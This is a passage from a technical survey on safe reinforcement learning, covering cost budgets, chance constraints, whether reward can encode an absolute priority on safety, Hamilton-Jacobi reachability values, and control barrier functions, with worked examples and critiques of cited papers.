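Haviv proposed applying the limit to every trajectory instead of to the average. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but it leaves no acceptable controller in the example with $x$ and $y$, because half of all trajectories enter the region with 20% bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what a decision can affect. The controller at $y$ would then choose the 20-dollar region whatever the starting state. This works well when luck and decisions are as separate as in this example, but is harder to apply when every action shifts the odds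 a little.

Any task that ends in either success or failure has regions that the system can never leave, so having such regions does not make the example contrived.

For a fixed penalty $\lambda$, the penalised problem is still an ordinary decision process, and Bellman's equation holds in every state the controller can reach. But the right penalty depends on the starting state. A risk budget of zero avoids this dependence, because chance outcomes in one branch cannot use up or free any budget for another.

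### Adding the remaining budget to the state

If the best action depends on how much budget is left, we can include that amount in the state. *Saute RL* (2022) does this for limits that every trajectory must respect. It adds a number $z_t$ that starts at the full budget $d$ and changes with each cost $c_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Dividing by the discount factor $\gamma_c$ expresses the remaining budget in terms of costs at the next step. With a budget of 1 and $\gamma_c = 0.9$, a cost of 0.28 leaves $0.72/0.9 = 0.8$. The total discounted cost stays within the budget exactly when the remaining budget $z_t$ never becomes negative.

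The budget now defines a failure set, the states where $z_t$ is below zero, and the method replaces the reward there with a fixed penalty. For any finite penalty, Bellman's equation holds again, so the best action depends only on the system's state and the remaining budget, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can look for it. In the earlier toy problem with a hard limit of five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A rule that uses both the physical state and the remaining budget can do this, but no rule based on the physical state alone can.

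The idea predates its use in deep learning. *Optimal control with reset-renewable resources* (2011) describes a similar method for finding the best path under a limited resource, which assigns an infinitely bad value when the budget is too small to reach the destination. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the controller chooses each action together with a budget for the next step.

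The remaining budget is also useful for limits on average cost, where *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) argues that it is often crucial. The paper also proposes changing the initial budget during training to reduce violations. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) extends the approach to systems with uncertain transition probabilities, where the constraint must hold in the worst case. It proves that a policy based on the state and the remaining budget is optimal, so the controller doesn't need to store the rest of its history.

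Including the budget in the state makes the problem larger. Dividing the budget into 100 levels gives 100 times as many states, and three separate budgets with 100 levels each give a million times as many.

### Limiting the chance of ever failing

Designers who want to limit the probability of failure itself, over the whole future, can use a joint chance constraint:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(x_t \text{ is outside the failure set for all } t\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

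A chance constraint is "joint" when it limits the risk of failure over the whole trajectory instead of at each step separately. The traditional approach uses Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of failing at some step is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step. An engineer who allows a 1% risk over 1,000 steps can therefore allow 0.001% per step. This is safe but often too strict, and the risk can't be split evenly over infinitely many steps.

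Cordiano and colleagues avoid the inequality by adding two memory bits to the state. One records whether the system has stayed safe so far. The other, $\psi_t$, is 1 only at the first violation, so it can be 1 at most once per trajectory. Its expected sum is therefore exactly the probability of ever failing:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\psi_t\Big] = \mathbb{P}(\text{the system ever fails})$$

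The chance constraint is now an ordinary cost budget. For the earlier robot, which stays in a forbidden zone for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred, the amount counted against this budget is 0.01 instead of 0.5. The risk is not discounted, so late failures count in full. The reward is still discounted, and the augmented state tracks its discount factor separately.

Such a limit is hard to meet over an infinite future, because a constant risk of 0.01% per step adds up to a 63% chance of failure within 10,000 steps and to certain failure in the long run. The risk per step therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total chance of failure below $\varepsilon$. Cordiano and colleagues point out that this can happen even with unbounded noise, for example if the noise gets weaker as the system settles.

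They then find the penalty for failure by alternating updates, as in other primal-dual methods, and claim that this yields a deterministic controller that is optimal and within the limit. This claim is too strong, because the proof assumes that the risk of the successive controllers converges, which it need not do. In the gambling example with a 1% limit on the probability of failure, the updates keep switching between always gambling and never gambling. Never gambling is the only deterministic choice within the limit, but it earns less than gambling one time in a hundred. The claim is more plausible for continuous systems in which the risk changes smoothly with the penalty.

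In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026), the limit applies to the probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds a threshold, and the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. Lu and Yi again track the remaining budget $b$. If $q_h(s,b)$ is the probability of overspending from state $s$ at step $h$, then

$$q_h(s,b) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\; q_{h+1}(s',b')$$

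where $a$ is the controller's action and $b'$ the budget after paying for it. At the end of the calculation, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. To be on the safe side, the method rounds budgets down and costs up, and uses the most harmful transition probabilities that are still consistent with the data. One set of samples can then certify any number of controllers, including those chosen after looking at the data.

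The number of samples required depends on how close to the limit the controller's risk may go. Lu and Yi compare the learned controller's return with that of the best controller whose risk stays at least $\rho$ below the limit, and the samples needed to certify safety grow as $1/\rho^2$. With a limit of 1%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes 25 times as many samples as a margin of 0.5. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. These results concern only the amount of data, because Lu and Yi assume that some solver can find the best certified controller and do not claim that it can do so in a reasonable time.

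## Can an absolute priority on safety be written as a reward?

Most of the methods in the previous section trade some safety for reward. A designer may instead want reward to decide only between controllers that are equally safe. Whether an agent can learn this absolute priority on safety from an ordinary reward is part of a wider dispute about what rewards can express.

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues appeal to this hypothesis when they argue that unsafe agents need a better reward function instead of a separate cost function.

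### Which goals can a reward express?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history lists everything the agent observes and does. Their first four conditions are the classic axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
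- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: a preference for $A$ over $B$ survives when we mix both with the same third option in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

A preference that satisfies these four axioms has a utility function on whole histories. The fifth axiom connects that utility to single steps. It requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which acts as the discount for that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when some reward function represents it, with discount factors that may vary from step to step.

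### No break-even point

"Safety first, reward second" is a lexicographic preference. The designer compares policies by their probability of failure, and by their return only if those probabilities are equal. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

Let $A$ be earning 1 safely, $B$ earning 0 safely, and $C$ failing. Continuity requires a probability of failure at which a mixture of $A$ and $C$ is equally good as $B$. With zero probability of failure, the mixture is just $A$, which is better than $B$, and with any higher probability it is worse than $B$ because it might fail. No probability makes the two equally good, so the preference violates continuity.

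An absolute priority on safety violates the continuity axiom of expected utility but satisfies the other three, so it is not obviously incoherent. Bowling and colleagues point out that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend expected utility to several dimensions.

They also show that a budget for expected cost can violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the budget allows a 10% risk of failure. Earning 0 safely is then better than a gamble that earns 1 but fails 20% of the time. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent faces this choice or earns 0 safely. The gamble's overall risk is now 10%, which is within the budget, so gambling becomes the better plan. The lottery winner in the previous section could squander the money for the same reason.

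### Every penalty sets an exchange rate

Suppose a risky action gains 1 and fails with probability $q$, and a failure reduces the return by $p$, including any later reward the agent loses by failing. The action changes the expected return by $1 - qp$, so the agent takes it whenever $qp$ is below 1. If $p$ is one million, the agent accepts any risk of failure below one in a million. Raising $p$ to one billion lowers that threshold to one in a billion, but the agent still accepts any risk below it.

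The rate also depends on the size of the gain and the delay before failure. For a gain of 1,000, the same agent accepts risks up to one in a thousand. If failure comes 500 steps after the action and $\gamma$ is 0.99, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 6,570, so the agent accepts a risk of nearly one in 6,570 for a gain of 1.

### Why a finite penalty can still be enough

This seems to contradict the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, in which a finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe. The two results are compatible, because the theorem concerns the optimal controllers of one particular system, and that system may not offer any trade that is worth making at the agent's exchange rate. (The rest of this explanation is an inference from the theorem, which covers only deterministic dynamics, and not a published result.)

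If a problem has finitely many states and actions and some controller is perfectly safe, there are finitely many deterministic controllers, so the unsafe ones have a smallest positive risk. If that risk is one in 10,000 and no controller can earn more than 50 above the best safe one, any penalty above 500,000 makes every unsafe controller worse than the best safe one. Randomising doesn't help, because a controller that gambles one time in a thousand gets a thousandth of the risk but also a thousandth of the gain.

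More generally, a penalty is large enough if it exceeds the best ratio of gain to risk that the system offers:

$$p \;>\; \sup_{\pi\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{J(\pi) - J_{\text{safe}}}{\rho(\pi)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the return of controller $\pi$, $J_{\text{safe}}$ is the best return of any safe controller, and $\rho(\pi)$ is the discounted risk of failure. In a deterministic system, this ratio stays finite if the time to failure is bounded. The pole with the weak motor and short horizon has no such bound, and its ratio grows without limit as the extra lean shrinks.

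The same thing can happen when failure is a matter of chance. Suppose a robot on an icy path chooses a speed $s$ between 0 and 1, gains $s$, and falls with probability $s^2$. If the penalty for falling is $p$, its penalised return is $s - ps^2$, which is highest at $s = 1/(2p)$. Standing still is safe but never optimal. With a penalty of one million, the robot moves at a speed of 0.0000005 and has a risk of falling of about one in four trillion. Most engineers would accept that risk, so the failure of the guarantee may not matter much here. If the robot fell with probability $s/100$ instead, any penalty above 100 would make it stand still.

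### When no option is safe

Unbounded noise is harder to handle because it can leave the kernel empty. Suppose a drone photographs a wall, and a gust moves the drone towards or away from the wall by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The drone has some chance of hitting the wall from any distance, about 3 in 100,000 from 4 metres and 3 in 10 million from 5 metres. Each metre of distance also reduces the reward by one unit, because the photographs get worse.

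The Minmax penalty aims to put safety strictly first. A wall-inspection drone that did this would fly as far from the wall as it could, because every extra metre lowers the risk. Reward would never affect its choice, since no two distances are equally safe, and the drone would be useless for inspection. With a collision penalty of one million, the best distance is 5.1 metres, and with one billion it is 6.3 metres, so neither penalty gives safety absolute priority.

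A defender of the reward hypothesis could therefore reply that hardly anybody wants an absolute priority on safety. People drive to a shop for something they could do without, although staying at home is usually safer. However, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can only encode goals whose values share a common scale. This excludes the goal of someone who believes that no amount of reward can make up for a death.

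### Limits on single rewards

Some goals cannot be expressed as rewards, even in tiny problems. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the designer accepts only the two controllers that take different actions in the two states. A reward that makes both of these controllers optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so the controllers that take the same action in both states are optimal too.

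Caution can be easier to express as a reward. Abel and colleagues also used a small grid with a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They counted only two controllers as acceptable. Beside the fire, both steer at right angles to their route and move forward only when they slip. A linear program found a reward that makes exactly these two optimal, and Q-learning quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's behaviour didn't quite match either controller.

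The linear program requires a model of how the environment works. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. A single failure penalty can work for any finite list of environments that each have a threshold, because the designer can set the penalty above the highest one. But if the list is infinite and the smallest risks approach zero, there may be no highest threshold.

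*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires a reward to rank all controllers correctly, not just the optimal one, because learning algorithms rarely find the optimum. The paper proves that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. This rules out lexicographic rankings, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree.

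This result does not conflict with the finite-penalty theorem. Suppose the penalty is one million and the best safe controller earns 2. A second controller earns 1 and fails in one run out of a billion, so it scores 0.999. A third never fails and earns nothing, so it scores 0. The best safe controller is still optimal, but the second controller has a higher penalised return than the third, even though an absolute priority on safety would rank the third higher. Training that stops before reaching the optimum may therefore settle on the wrong controller.

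(Skalse and Abate's result for constrained objectives has an exception for cases where no controller can exceed the required level, on the grounds that no controller then satisfies the constraint. But when the requirement is zero risk, safe controllers reach the required level exactly. The exception should cover only levels that no controller can reach.)

Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what is possible, such as always being able to return to the start. In any single environment, some reward expresses such an instruction, but in general no single reward expresses it in every environment. Staying in the viability kernel is one such instruction. A failure penalty avoids the difficulty, because a controller that never fails has never left the kernel. For robots trained in imperfect simulators, Skalse and Abate suggest a stricter instruction to avoid states from which a quick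 failure is possible. A failure penalty does not help with this one.

Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses cost budgets to argue against the reward hypothesis. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic controller is optimal from every starting state. In his example, moving from a left state to a right state gains 1 but does one unit of harm, starting on the right earns one unit of credit, and the average harm must not exceed the average credit. The best controller stays on the left with probability 2/3 if the system starts there 75% of the time, and with probability 1/3 if it starts there 60% of the time. No single reward on the same states and actions singles out these controllers. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) also shows that rewards that stay fixed over time cannot express a wider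 class of problems, including those with cost budgets.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints, but still recommends research on single rewards. Algorithms built for single rewards can solve constrained problems if the penalty for risk keeps changing during training. He argues that the penalty should change faster than the controller. Most papers that update the two at different speeds change the controller faster, which made it oscillate between extremes in his small simulation. His objection to the hypothesis is weaker when no risk is allowed, because a finite penalty can then be enough.

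### Does a larger state help?

A common reply to such counterexamples is that the agent's state is missing information. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between earning 0 and 1, and has to keep the variance of its total low. If low variance matters enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so it has to remember the first reward. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem. The same fix works for the controllers that must take different actions in two states.

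Both of these goals violate only the fifth axiom, which concerns single steps. A lexicographic preference violates continuity, which concerns whole histories, so giving the agent more memory cannot fix the violation. Adding the remaining budget to the state does not create an absolute priority either, because a finite penalty for exceeding the budget still sets a rate at which safety can be traded for reward.

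### Learning with priorities

The alternative to combining objectives into a single number is a lexicographic agent, which learns a separate value function for each objective and compares actions on the most important one first. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses this approach for agents that have to follow norms. The simplest version first minimises expected violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms that the agent has defeated (roughly, norms it has made inapplicable), and finally maximises reward. This limits basic cases of dodging norms, but it cannot handle situations where a second, fully compliant path leads to the goal. Another version therefore ranks two more value functions above the reward.

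Learned values are almost never exactly equal, so under a strict priority on safety, tiny errors in the safety estimates would decide nearly every choice. Practical methods therefore need some tolerance. In *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the tolerance is a budget for expected cost.

LexiSafe learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, so it does no dangerous exploration. Each training step first adjusts the controller to imitate recorded actions with low expected cost, then adjusts it to imitate actions with high expected reward. To stop the second adjustment from undoing the first, LexiSafe subtracts a cost term with a learned multiplier, as primal-dual methods do. This still weighs risk against reward, so the method's priority on safety is far from absolute.

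Its safety guarantee is also limited to the controller that results from minimising cost, before any adjustment for reward. For that controller, Yang and colleagues prove that the cost exceeds the budget by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. They assume that the final controller will retain the safety it has learned.

They tested LexiSafe on 12 simulated tasks from a standard benchmark, with 250 test runs per task. It kept the average cost within the budget on all of them, as did two earlier methods, FISOR and LSPC-O. These are the averages over the 12 tasks, with cost as a share of the budget:

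| Method | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 |

LexiSafe earned the highest reward, apparently partly because it used more of the cost budget. Yang and colleagues treat all costs within the budget as equally safe, so LexiSafe ranks first by their criterion. The ranking would be reversed if lower cost took strict priority.

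Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe in a driving simulator with two costs, one for crashes and one for speeding. LexiSafe brought whichever cost they ranked first within its limit, then the other, and then raised the reward while keeping to both limits. They compared it with an agent that maximised a weighted sum of the reward and the two costs, trying weights for crashes from 10 to 5,000. None of these weights gave a satisfactory controller, and raising the weight did not reliably reduce crashes. However, they kept the weight on speeding at 1, while LexiSafe adjusts a multiplier for each cost during training. LexiSafe's advantage may come from adjusting these multipliers as much as from the order of priorities.

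## Can a value function tell safe states from unsafe ones?

An agent that puts safety first needs a measure of safety that does not depend on reward. The measures used so far, such as discounted risk and expected cost, are sums over a trajectory. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, instead measures safety by the worst moment of a trajectory.

### The worst moment on the safest trajectory

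The engineer first chooses a safety margin $g(s)$, a number that is negative exactly when state $s$ is a failure. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. The reachability value is the smallest margin met on the safest available trajectory:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

The value is zero or more exactly when $s$ is in the viability kernel. Its size shows how much safety margin the safest controller would leave.

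For the car that can brake at 5 m/s², let the margin be the distance to the wall, with distances beyond the wall counted as negative. Braking fully from the start keeps the car as far from the wall as possible, so $V = d - v^2/10$. At 20 m/s, the value is 20 m if the car starts 60 m from the wall and −10 m if it starts 30 m away.

This value has its own Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$:

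$$V(s) = \min\big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V(s') \,\big\}$$

The worst moment is either now or later, and the next state's value accounts for the later case. Engineers traditionally solve the resulting equation on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables need ten billion points. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

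### Why learning needs a discount

Reinforcement learning could avoid the grid by learning $V$ from experience, but the equation above has many wrong solutions. Suppose the lowest margin anywhere is −10 and the initial guess is −100 everywhere. The right-hand side is then also −100 everywhere, so the guess satisfies the equation and training will not correct it. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that grid methods therefore have to use the margin itself as the initial guess.

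Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem by adding a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V(s') \,\big\}$$

Here $\gamma$ acts as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends immediately, and the worst margin is then the current one. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after an update, because the update multiplies the gap by $\gamma$ and taking a minimum or a maximum never widens it. This shrinking, called contraction, makes repeated updates converge to the same answer from any initial guess, which lets standard algorithms such as Q-learning work. Fisac and colleagues used this property to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

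The discount also changes the answer. Suppose a cart without brakes rolls towards a drop at one metre per step. Its margin is its distance from the drop, or −1 once it has fallen. The cart is doomed from every distance, so the true value is always −1. One metre from the drop, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$. Two metres away it is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.52$, and so on:

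| Distance from the drop | True value | Value with $\gamma=0.9$ | Value with $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (fallen) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 m | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| 2 m | −1 | −0.52 | −0.95 |
| 3 m | −1 | −0.17 | −0.91 |
| 4 m | −1 | 0.25 | −0.86 |
| 6 m | −1 | 1.25 | −0.73 |
| 14 m | −1 | 6.83 | 0.14 |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the cart looks safe from 4 metres on, and with $\gamma=0.99$ from 14 metres on. The discounted value never marks a safe state as unsafe, because ending an episode early can't add bad moments. It can leave them out, however, so the discounted value can mark a doomed state as safe, which is the more dangerous mistake.

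Discounting can also lead to unsafe actions. Suppose that at 7 metres the cart can switch to a siding, where it stays half a metre from the drop forever. The siding has a value of 0.5 for any discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, rolling on leads to a state with a value of 1.25, so the controller chooses to roll on and the cart falls.

### Getting the sign right

The distortion disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ gradually during training. Rao and colleagues, who build on the same equation, also treat the resulting safe set as exact only in that limit. But the contraction disappears in that limit too. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a coupling between stable training and accurate values.

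Another remedy is to count a state as safe only if its value exceeds a positive cut-off. Akametalu and colleagues use a slightly different discounted value, which also marks too few states as unsafe. They show that a high enough cut-off excludes every doomed state. If margins are at most $L$, the discount rate is $\lambda$, and every trajectory reaches its worst moment within time $\bar\tau$, the cut-off is $L(1-e^{-\lambda\bar\tau})$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\bar\tau = 2$, this is 18% of $L$. The method needs a bound on time, much as the failure penalty did. It also rejects some safe states, and no single cut-off gives the exact set.

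A neater idea is to discount the margin itself, because multiplying it by $\gamma^t$ shrinks it but can't change its sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) gives a Bellman equation for this kind of value and proves that it is a contraction whose solution keeps the exact set. The proof is for reaching a target, but the argument for avoiding failure is analogous. For the cart, the value 14 metres away with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $-0.9^{14}$, or −0.23, which has the correct sign.

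The drawback is that over an unlimited future, every safe state has a value of exactly zero, because discounting shrinks its margins towards zero. The function still separates safe states from unsafe ones, but no longer shows how large a safe state's margin is. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state that fails by a margin of −1 after 500 steps has a value of −0.007, which a neural network would have to distinguish from zero. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains an exact set differently, using a cost that accumulates along the trajectory.

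Other methods do not discount the value. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) solves the problem over a limited number of steps, so the undiscounted values cannot diverge. Chen and colleagues look ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and record the worst margin along the way. They use the current value estimate at the end of those steps only some of the time, which is enough for a contraction. One parameter controls stability and another controls accuracy.

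In tests on a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, both in simulation and on hardware, the method identified unsafe states and estimated margins more accurately than the one-step discounted method. However, the learned value function was for a fixed walking controller, whose safe set may be much smaller than the kernel. The work also relied on the assumption that a robot still upright at the end of a recording would stay upright.

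A network trained on a sound equation can still make errors. Hsu and colleagues study tasks where the system must reach a goal without failing on the way. Discounting treats an episode that ends before the goal as unsuccessful, so the exact discounted value never wrongly indicates success. Their trained networks did wrongly predict success, at rates of 7 to 8% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23% for a pursuit game between two cars. The researchers recommend checking each prediction of success by simulating the learned controller from that state.

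### Control barrier functions

Knowing which states are safe does not by itself tell a controller how to stay among them. A control barrier function does this by limiting the actions allowed in each state. It is a function $h$ that is zero or more on some safe set and negative outside it, and it allows an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the system is to the edge of the set, the more slowly $h$ is allowed to fall, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. For $h$ to be valid, every state in the set must have at least one allowed action. If the controller always picks an allowed action, the system never leaves the set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls this property forward invariance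 and uses it as its definition of safety.

For the car, $h = d - v^2/10$ is a valid barrier function. If the car brakes at $u$ m/s², then $\dot h = -v(1-u/5)$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the condition becomes

$$u \;\ge\; 5\left(1 - \frac{0.5\,h}{v}\right)$$

At 20 m/s, the car needs no braking at 80 m from the wall, 2.5 m/s² at 60 m, 3.75 m/s² at 50 m, and full braking at 40 m. A steeper $\alpha$ would let it brake later and harder.

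*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the standard overview by Ames and colleagues, explains that earlier conditions lacked this slack. They did not let the system move towards the edge at all, which was stricter than necessary and motivated the modern version. For the car, $h$ stays constant only under full braking, so the earlier condition would require full braking at any distance.

A valid barrier function is hard to find because in every state of the set, the system must have an available action that satisfies the condition. The distance to the wall fails as a choice for $h$ because it falls at rate $v$ however hard the car brakes, so close to the wall no action satisfies the condition. If the engineer thinks the brakes can deliver 10 m/s² when they can only deliver 5, the barrier becomes $d - v^2/20$, which also fails because even full braking doesn't stop $h$ from falling at the edge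 of that set.

Engineers usually choose a set smaller than the kernel, but it must be one that a controller can keep the system in. The viable states at least 50 m from the wall, for example, do not meet this requirement, because a car at exactly 50 m and 20 m/s will get closer whatever the controller does. Massiani and colleagues think designing a barrier function is often as hard as designing an optimal controller.

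An exact reachability value solves this problem in discrete time. Its Bellman equation implies that some action leads to a state with a value at least as high as the current state's. A controller can therefore keep the system in the set of states with value at least $c$, for any $c$ that some state attains. For the car, the reachability value and the barrier function have the same formula. The discounted value does not guarantee that such an action exists. With $\gamma=0.9$, the cart 4 metres from the drop has a value of 0.25, and its only possible next state has a value of −0.17.

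### Where to put the threshold

A safe value function can also mark the kernel, but the right cut-off is not always zero. Under the zeroth-order condition, every viable state is worth more than every doomed one. Massiani and colleagues show that the kernel is then the set of states with $V_p(x) \ge c$, for any threshold $c$ in the range

$$\sup_U V_p \;<\; c \;\le\; \inf_K V$$

where $K$ is the kernel and $U$ the set of doomed states. (In discrete time, a large enough penalty makes the same simple rule work.)

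For the shelf robot with a failure penalty of 10 and a fall lasting 1 time unit, the range of thresholds runs from −3.05 to −0.99. A threshold of zero would wrongly mark nearly the whole shelf as unsafe, because driving along the shelf reduces the total reward and gives every position except the far end a negative value.

If no reward is negative, a threshold of zero always separates safe states from unsafe ones once the penalty is large enough. In the simplest case, every task reward is set to zero, and any positive penalty makes the value zero inside the kernel and negative outside. With a penalty of 1, this is the same function that the reachability approach produces by discounting a margin of −1 at failure.

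Negative rewards inside the kernel can make the range of valid thresholds very narrow. For the simulated satellite that loses reward for speed and thrust, the valid thresholds run only from −4.54 to −4.53 with the smallest whole-number penalty that works, so a guess would almost certainly fall outside that range.

The range is narrow partly because of the choice of penalty, however. Each extra unit of penalty lowers the values outside the kernel by at least 0.0054, the fraction of the penalty left after discounting in the slowest failures. Doubling the penalty from 136 to 272 would therefore widen the range from 0.01 to more than 0.7. If the goal is to recover the kernel, this is a reason to set the penalty above the minimum, although a smaller penalty makes the values easier to learn.

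A threshold of zero gives the satellite a smaller set than the kernel. Massiani and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to keep the system inside such a subset. For example, suppose a viable satellite cannot avoid losing one unit of reward two steps from now, and loses nothing afterwards. With $\gamma=0.6$, its value is −0.36 now, −0.6 at the next step and then −1. With a threshold of −0.5, the satellite starts inside the set and has to leave it at the next step, although it is never in danger.

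Zero is an exception if the values are exact and no reward is positive. From any viable state with a value of zero, the satellite can then avoid every loss forever without leaving the set of such states. But this set may be tiny, and small errors in a learned value function could leave it empty.

### When the result is also a barrier function

Massiani and colleagues prove that subtracting a valid threshold from a safe value function gives a control barrier function for the kernel. The result also requires the kernel to be closed and bounded, the value function to be smooth inside it, and the function's slope to be nonzero at the kernel's edge.

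Applying this result takes care, because the standard barrier condition protects an edge only where $h$ is zero. For the shelf robot with a penalty of 10, a threshold of −2 is in the valid range. But at the near edge of the shelf, $h$ is about 1.01, and driving towards the drop lowers it by only 0.007 per time unit. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition allows this, and the robot drives off.

The highest valid threshold, −0.993, fixes this example by making $h$ zero at the near edge. In systems with more state variables, the value usually varies along the kernel's edge, so no threshold makes $h$ zero everywhere on it. A discrete-time check avoids the problem by evaluating $h$ at the next state. If that state is outside the kernel, its value is below the threshold, so the check rejects the action.

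### Reading a learned value function as a barrier

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, use such a discrete-time check. Their agent is the one described earlier that earns 1 per step until it fails, so that a safe state is worth 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. They subtract a threshold $R$ from the learned value to get $h$, and require that from every state with $h \ge 0$, some action leads to a next state $x'$ with

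$$h(x') \ge (1-a)\,h(x)$$

where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. They prove that this still works for imperfect value estimates, provided that the error is everywhere below $\gamma^H/(2(1-\gamma))$, where $H$ is the longest time to failure in steps.

For $H=10$ the tolerance is about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, which Tan and colleagues rightly call very permissive. (Their worked example gives 47, which does not match their bound.) But the tolerance shrinks to 18 if failures can take 100 steps, and to 0.3 if they can take 500. Tan and colleagues recommend a threshold of 50. With $\gamma=0.99$, this threshold classifies a doomed state as safe if the agent can survive there for 69 steps or more.

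The experiments tested the idea on CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. Ordinary scores do not show whether a value function is a good barrier, so the experiments used two new measures. Validity is the share of sampled states that meet the barrier conditions, and coverage is the share that $h$ marks as safe. Both are necessary because a function that marks no states as safe has perfect validity but is useless.

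They then let a random controller act, but replaced its action with the one of highest estimated value whenever the estimate for the random action fell below the threshold. The table gives averages over five training runs for three versions of the network:

| Network | Return when balancing (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage | Steps survived by the constrained random controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
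| Plain | 493 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Output limited to the possible range | 500 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 21 |
| Plain, also trained on failure states | 465 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 21 |

The plain network balanced the pole almost perfectly, yet its barrier was valid in fewer than half of the sampled states. An agent that performs well visits few dangerous states, so its value estimates there can be badly wrong without affecting its score. Combining a limit on the network's output with training on failure states raised validity to about 100%, and starting episodes from more varied states increased coverage. Even the best barrier did not prevent every failure. Validity is estimated from sampled states, and the sample can miss a few bad ones.

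Tan and colleagues also used recorded data to train barriers for three simulated walking robots. For two of the three, recordings of random behaviour gave the best barriers, better than those from recordings of expert walking. This fits the CartPole result, because the barrier was again used to constrain random actions, and expert recordings contain few of the states those actions lead to.

### From samples to proofs

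A proof has to cover every state in a region, which requires a model of the dynamics as well as the network. One approach uses SMT solvers, programs that search for a counterexample to a logical formula and can establish that none exists. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) uses such a solver on a toy system and a model of a power converter. Accounting for the limits on the control input required extra variables and made verification take longer. But a barrier verified without those limits might rely on actions that the machine can't take, such as braking harder than a car's brakes allow.

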